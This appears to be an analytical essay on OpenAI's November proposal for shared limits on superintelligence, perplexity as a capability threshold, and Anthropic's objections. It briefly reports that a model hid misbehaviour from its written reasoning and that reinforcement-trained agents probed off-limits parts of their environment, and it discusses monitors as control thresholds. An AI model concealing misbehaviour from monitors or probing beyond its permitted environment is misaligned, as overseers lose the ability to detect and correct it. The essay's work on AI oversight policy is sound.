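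Only the bill on chatbots and young people, however, would place significant new duties directly on companies like OpenAI. Of the other three, one would set up a process for approving independent assessors, another would regulate AI auditors, and the third would require DNA suppliers to follow federal screening standards. All four bills had already passed the legislature, so the endorsements could influence only the governor's decision.

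OpenAI wants a federal law that would require common tests, independent assessments, security measures and incident reports. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reported that the company urged Congress to act before adjourning in December, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. A single national law would make either company's future easier for investors to predict.

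In June OpenAI said that such a law, once in place, should override state laws on the same risks. OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* argues that conflicting rules would cause confusion over which models a developer may release, and that the United States needs a national system before it can lead on global standards. This is reasonable if Congress passes a law at least as strict as the ones it replaces, but a weaker law would remove protections that OpenAI says it supports.

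OpenAI was the first American company to sign the code of practice for the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but the code helps companies meet duties that the Act makes compulsory, so signing was more a way to obey the law than an extra burden.

Political donations by OpenAI's president make the company's position on regulation harder to judge. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) says that the company has given nothing to candidates or to super PACs, political funds that can raise unlimited sums. But its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife have personally supported Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours lighter regulation of AI. OpenAI says it neither directs the group nor has insight into its operations. The company isn't responsible for every employee's donations, but Brockman helps lead it, and six months after that statement he co-signed OpenAI's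 proposal for limits on superintelligence. Lawmakers may reasonably wonder whether he would spend more to promote those limits or lighter regulation.

The US president has also refused to slow AI development, which makes a binding American limit unlikely for now. OpenAI can't be blamed for that refusal, but it lets the company call for a limit with little risk of soon having to obey one. An agreement between developers would be a better test of OpenAI's willingness to accept limits, because developers could start one without the president.

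### The proposal of 30 November

Altman and Brockman proposed such an agreement on 30 November. It would set "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people and require proof of sufficient safeguards before each new threshold.

The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes Altman and Brockman's reason for having limits, which is that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond our understanding. This goes further than the April principles, in which Altman treated alignment as a problem to solve before moving on, because here OpenAI accepts that solving it might not be enough.

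It makes sense to base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do, because without monitoring they can't check whether any other safeguard is working. The choice is also demanding for OpenAI, which found in its own tests that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal misbehaviour in its written reasoning.

Suppose developers agreed that, before training a model beyond a certain level, each must have monitors that catch 95 per cent of deliberately planted misbehaviour. A developer whose monitors caught 80 per cent could keep selling its existing models, but it would have to improve the monitors before training a stronger one. The next threshold would have its own requirement. These percentages are invented, because OpenAI gave none.

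The proposal still names no first limit, judge or penalty, the gaps that Constantin identified. OpenAI says society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but it does not say how society would decide. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on technology and education, called OpenAI's principles a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if the proposal is the start of a negotiation, but he is right that the principles set no binding limits on OpenAI today.

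### Perplexity as a measure

A threshold needs a scale. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts the next word of a text it has not seen. If the model gave the words that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is:

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

If a model gives the three words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64. The cube root of the product is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

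Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called loss, which is 1.39 for the first model in this example and 0.69 for the second. In practice they count tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads, and measure loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's figures even though they would show competitors where the company stood. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main ones. The last column converts them on the assumption that OpenAI used natural logarithms.

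| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

Small changes in the score can therefore come with very large changes in what a model can do. Pachocki thinks another burst of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. If so, developers have little time to agree on a first limit before they pass the level where it would be most useful.

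Perplexity also compares models only with one another, so no score on the scale marks human ability. OpenAI wants to limit how far AI exceeds people, and somebody would still have to decide which score is too far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A limit at 0.70 might stop a dangerous ability from appearing, or models might gain that ability just before they reach the limit.

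### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), said he was eager to collaborate on shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve. Within two weeks, Pachocki's disclosure had led to an exchange of data that rivals rarely share.

But Kaplan thought basing a limit on loss had three drawbacks. Loss misses much of what makes models capable, developers can easily game it, and the limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

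OpenAI's own figures support his point about missing capabilities. Mowshowitz observed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI made nearly all of its progress in that period through later training and through models that reason before they answer. A limit set at GPT-4's score would have allowed almost all of that progress.

Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capability still rose 52 per cent as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. On that estimate, a year under a fixed limit would still produce roughly six months of ordinary progress. Ivanov was unsure whether the result applies to companies like OpenAI, especially if a limit led them to put more effort into other kinds of training.

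A developer could game the score by changing how its model divides text into tokens. If a model's total uncertainty over a passage is 99 units, splitting the passage into 100 tokens gives a log-perplexity of 0.99. Splitting it into 125 shorter tokens gives 0.79, though the model predicts the passage no better. A developer trying to stay above a minimum score would use longer tokens. Developers could prevent this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens, but the choice of test passages also affects the score. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's graph does not correct for a change in how its own models divide text.

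The push towards reinforcement learning may be the most worrying of the three. A limit on pretraining alone would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which had already rewarded OpenAI's agents for probing off-limits parts of their environment.

OpenAI does not appear to have replied to Kaplan by 5 December, but its earlier proposals contain a partial answer. It wants to use perplexity alongside other tests, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The safety documentation OpenAI proposed in September would put a condition on reinforcement learning, so the two proposals together would cover both main stages of training. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits on. Even an imperfect measure is useful if developers publish it regularly and add others.

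### The cost of being careful alone

Altman and Brockman say OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost". They argue that developers need shared rules so that the cautious ones don't fall behind. Suppose OpenAI is one month ahead of a rival, and a new safety requirement takes three months to meet. OpenAI would fall two months behind if it alone met the requirement, but if both companies did, it would keep its lead and the public would get two safer models.

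The Charter's stop-and-assist clause dealt with this problem by committing OpenAI to stop competing with a rival and assist it. The November proposal is for every developer to accept the same delay, so OpenAI would give up much less. Unlike the clause, the proposal could also work when OpenAI is in the lead or several developers are level.

A shared rule works only if each developer believes the others are obeying it. Each developer measures its own models' perplexity on text it chooses, and none of the four assessors at OpenAI has a published role that includes checking those figures. The best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the leaders on cyber tasks in mid-2026, so developers outside the agreement could catch up if only the leaders waited and the delay lasted longer than that. This is a reason to include China, as OpenAI suggested in May.

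### The proposal and the collaboration sentence

Altman expected that OpenAI would at times solve serious problems with others before proceeding, and the November proposal is consistent with much of that. OpenAI identifies human control of superintelligence as a serious problem and says developers should have to show adequate safeguards before they go further. Anthropic, one of the "other AGI efforts" Altman had in mind, has offered to collaborate.

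But OpenAI has not met the condition. It has not said that it will stop at any point and wait until it and its partners agree they have solved the problem. It also has not named a government or international agency to take part in that decision. When it did stop in September, OpenAI alone decided it was safe to restart.

OpenAI could go further without a treaty. As Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea, each developer could adopt the common limits individually and promise not to cross one until its ability to monitor its models had reached a stated milestone. OpenAI could publish such a limit now, on the condition that Anthropic and Google adopt the same one, so it would not fall behind them if they refused. If they accepted, anyone could see whether OpenAI stopped when it reached the limit.
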